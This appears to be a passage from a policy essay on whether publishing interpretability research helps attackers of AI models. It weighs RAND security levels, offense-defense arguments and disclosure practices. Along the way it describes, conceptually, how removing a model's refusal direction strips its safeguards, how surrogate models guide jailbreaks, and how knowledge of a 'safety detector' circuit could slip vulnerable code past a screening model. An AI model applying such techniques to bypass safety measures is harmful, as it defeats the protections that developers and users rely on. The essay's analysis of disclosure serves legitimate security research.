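The researchers then tested the attack outdoors by fixing printed patterns to a Jeep and filming it from a drone. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detection models. The patterns had cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the field they stopped working once the drone rose above about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances. Even a pattern that worked on 99% of video frames would let the system identify a moving vehicle about every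 3.3 seconds.

Their test on voice recordings is closer to the question about interpretability. One attack used full knowledge of a speech-recognition model to add static too faint for people to notice, which cut a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 70%. Lowering the recording's sampling rate, which requires no knowledge of any model, cut accuracy to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the first attack's inventors designed it to fool transcription. But an attacker who wanted to hide a speaker's identity would have done better by lowering the sampling rate.

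Attacks on language models are usually easy to deliver. A jailbreak reaches the model exactly as the attacker typed it, whereas distance or camera angle can spoil an attack on a vision system. Delivery is difficult only for instructions hidden in documents, because the rival's agent may never read them.

The small penalty for lacking the weights probably doesn't carry over to language models either. In the photograph test, the surrogate did the same narrow task as its target and differed only modestly from it. Language models differ more from one another, and suffixes built on one often fail on another. For example, GCG suffixes never got a harmful answer from GPT-5.

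Other parts of the study are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder who can alter data inside a military network could also do something more destructive. The same is true of an intruder who could steer a rival's running copy. They also found that attackers often have cheaper and more effective options than the attacks in academic papers. They advise the military to protect its models' weights and training data and to keep up with the academic literature on attacks, but they do not recommend restricting that literature.

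### Whether ideas need guarding like weights

In later RAND work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the five security levels for weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques or know-how that make AI systems more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. Their three categories cover training, improvements made after training, and better ways to run a finished model. Neither the categories nor their detailed examples include interpretability.

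The definition would exclude most findings about refusal, because knowing how a model represents refusal doesn't make the model faster or more capable. However, a steering technique that improved a product might qualify. The definition also excludes general knowledge that is already public, which now includes directional ablation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, but some of their reasoning applies here. They observe that small ideas are the hardest to keep secret, because one person can pass them on in conversation. The method for finding a refusal direction is such an idea, since it mainly involves subtracting one average from another. They also note that a stolen insight is only as useful as what its new owner can do with it. Instructions for directional ablation are of little use to somebody without a model's weights, just as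 a training recipe is of little use without the computing power to follow it.

Secrecy would also place heavy demands on a company and its staff. At the fourth of the researchers' security levels, which should stop most operations by leading state hackers, a company reviews what its staff publish and restricts their foreign travel. At the fifth, staff may have to live on site. The experts the researchers consulted disagreed about whether such restrictions were worthwhile, even for secrets that could save a competitor years of work.

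### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more general way to decide what to publish. They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, an early text generator whose largest versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision used arguments from software security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed these arguments too readily.

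Security researchers first ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether they can use it. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everybody to adopt it.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into that zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight can help even very capable attackers, while code and easy-to-use tools mostly help less capable ones.

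Publishing a software flaw is usually the better choice because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system with one that had no master key.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can retrain the model or add a classifier, and the change protects every user at once. The developer can't alter copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

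A paper on directional ablation doesn't contain enough to attack a guarded model without its weights, and a state skilled enough to steal the weights could probably have worked out the method for itself. The paper is most likely to help hobbyists and small-time criminals who have downloaded models but might not have worked out the method themselves. This fits what 10a Labs found on Hugging Face, where the number of new uncensored models rose sharply after a free tool automated the method.

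Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expect that publishing AI research that could be misused will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. This reason is much weaker for a guarded model's refusals, because the model's owner can change them. Their conclusion also leaves out the benefits of open science unrelated to security.

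### A listed risk and a national asset

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks, lists "misuse of interpretability techniques" among the dangers that writers of safety standards should consider. It mentions finding the neurons that encode safety features and weakening them, which requires the weights. It also mentions using knowledge of a model's workings to develop attacks on it, which might not require the weights if the knowledge comes from a surrogate model.

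The catalogue is a checklist, and Gipiškis and colleagues do not claim that its risks are equally likely or severe. The entry is therefore evidence that specialists consider the misuse possible, but not that they consider it a large threat. PromptRiskDB, an online database, repeats the entry as *Misuse of interpretability techniques* and lists 12 possible mitigations. One of them, deepfake detection, would not stop anyone from editing a model's activations.

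*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists malicious exploitation among the field's risks, along with false confidence, failures in deployment and resources diverted from other work.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* treats the same research as a national asset. It recommends that the US government fund interpretability research and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI. It also proposes agreements under which security testers would look for weaknesses in high-stakes systems and interpretability researchers would help fix them. One hoped-for benefit is better defence against jailbreaks, based on an understanding of how models process harmful prompts.

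The memo doesn't discuss misuse or whether the United States should withhold any results from its rivals. It is consistent with the risk catalogue, since research can be worth funding even if some of its results would be dangerous to publish.

The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, says that knowing which internal circuits produce a harmful behaviour could help an attacker target them more precisely with a prompt injection, but might also help defenders. Participants noted that this kind of analysis still required great expertise and that some studies covered only toy examples.

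Researchers who publish attacks often don't discuss possible misuse. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of papers on the security of language technology, found that most didn't mention it. Those that did differed on whether their work carried any risk. Claims that it carried none were more common in papers about defences. Shevlane and Dafoe give a reason to doubt such claims: somebody who knows how a detection system works can use that knowledge to avoid it.

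### The argument over restriction

None of these assessments reports an official ruling on whether publishing interpretability findings endangers closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses the broader question of whether AI developed for defence will also strengthen attackers, but does not settle it.

The simplest reason not to worry about publication is that a reader without a model's weights can neither find its refusal direction nor remove it. This protection may not last, because most leading companies are probably well below the security level that RAND thinks could stop a determined state. If a model's weights were stolen in 2028, the thief could draw on every paper published before then.

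Some of those papers would be out of date. In Young's tests, later versions of the edit mostly worked much better on newer models than the original did, so a future thief would want the latest methods. Withholding new work could therefore still make some difference.

Publishing an ablation method would make less difference to a thief who could fine-tune the model instead. Ablation has a clearer advantage on models that developers have hardened against fine-tuning, but researchers have beaten such safeguards by fine-tuning too.

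A state that never gets the weights might still use published findings to improve attacks built on a surrogate model. This is a better argument for restricting publication than one that depends on the weights leaking later. Dumitrescu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both improved their attacks with signals from inside a surrogate.

However, those gains are over unguided versions of the same attacks, and black-box methods already work well against many closed models. While that remains true, withholding interpretability papers would do very little to protect closed models. If developers learn to stop black-box attacks, guidance from a surrogate model could become more valuable, and so could keeping that guidance secret.

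The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of tests for how well models resist jailbreaks, distinguishes releases that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It treats the risk as especially serious when attacks transfer between models, work at scale or apply to open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally. By this standard, a paper reporting that safety neurons can guide an attack is less worrying than a program that carries out the attack or a collection of finished prompts.

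Secrecy would also keep findings from defenders. Coalson and Hong needed to know about refusal directions before they could train models to refuse without them. Xiong and colleagues used the same line of research to warn developers that harmless-looking steering vectors can weaken refusals. If the early work had stayed secret, outside researchers like these would have had to rediscover it first.

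How much defenders would lose if findings were withheld depends on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that when large technology companies are responsible for the defence, they may be the most likely to discover an insight independently. Several leading AI developers do their own interpretability research, so they would often learn of a weakness without reading about it. Smaller developers, academics and outside auditors would lose more.

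Published AI security research covers attacks more often than defences, but the gap is smaller at AI conferences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers at security conferences, and 332 and 297 at AI conferences. Several of the largest AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, had more defence papers than attack papers. The counts don't show whether attackers or defenders benefit, because developers also read attack papers to learn what they need to fix.

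Such findings would be hard to keep secret. Finding a refusal direction takes little compute and requires only an open-weight model, so a rival state with competent researchers could make the same discovery without help.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept this as a reason to publish, but they reject a similar argument, that some other researcher will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned that way, nobody would withhold anything. They suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

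*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) draws on the long history of similar disputes in software security to argue that secrecy can make a system harder to attack but gives false confidence when it is the main protection. A capable attacker may find a flaw that nobody has published, so software security researchers often tell the maker first and publish after a delay.

The same arrangement could work for a guarded model, which has one owner to notify, but would work less well for an open-weight model.

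### Details of one closed model

Most of the argument so far concerns general findings that anyone can reproduce on an open-weight model, such as the discovery that chat models tend to have a refusal direction. Only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer has given access, can study its internals, so publishing findings about that model may tell an attacker something they could not learn any other way.

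Some internal details would still be useless to an outsider, such as the model's refusal direction, because nobody can add or remove it through a chat window. A list of phrases that suppress the features behind the model's refusals would be much more dangerous, because an attacker could type the phrases in.

Published activations might also help an attacker choose a surrogate. Jailbreaks transfer more predictably between similar models, but an outsider normally can't calculate Angell and colleagues' similarity score for a closed model. If the developer released activations for a large set of ordinary prompts, an attacker could find the open-weight model most similar to the closed one, or check whether distillation had made a surrogate more similar. This follows from how the score works, but Angell and colleagues did not test such an attack.

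*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) describes a case closer to counter-AI. It examines the circuits that a language model uses to find security flaws in software, including a mechanism it calls a "safety detector". The paper warns that someone who knew what this mechanism responds to could try to write vulnerable code that the model would pass as safe. If a rival screened its software with that model, an attacker might get a flaw past it without accessing the weights.

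The paper nevertheless favours openness, on the grounds that people who rely on a security tool need to understand how it fails. It recommends that owners use findings about circuits in their own tests and watch for evasion attempts. This position is reasonable for a research model but harder to defend for a system that a military uses in secret, because its owner can run the same tests without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues' advice for military systems also supports secrecy. They say that each missing piece of information about a system generally forces an adversary to use more resources to attack it.

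*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends partial publication of benchmark results, and the same approach could suit findings about a closed model. The model's developer would publish overall results, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples, and decide whether to release the rest based on how severe the weakness is and whether anyone can patch it.

The developer of a closed model could also wait to publish the details of a weakness until it has repaired the weakness or retired the model. Retiring the model may not make the details safe to release if its replacement comes from the same pretraining run. Chang and colleagues found that such models share nearly all their weaknesses, so an account of the old model's internals may still describe the new one.
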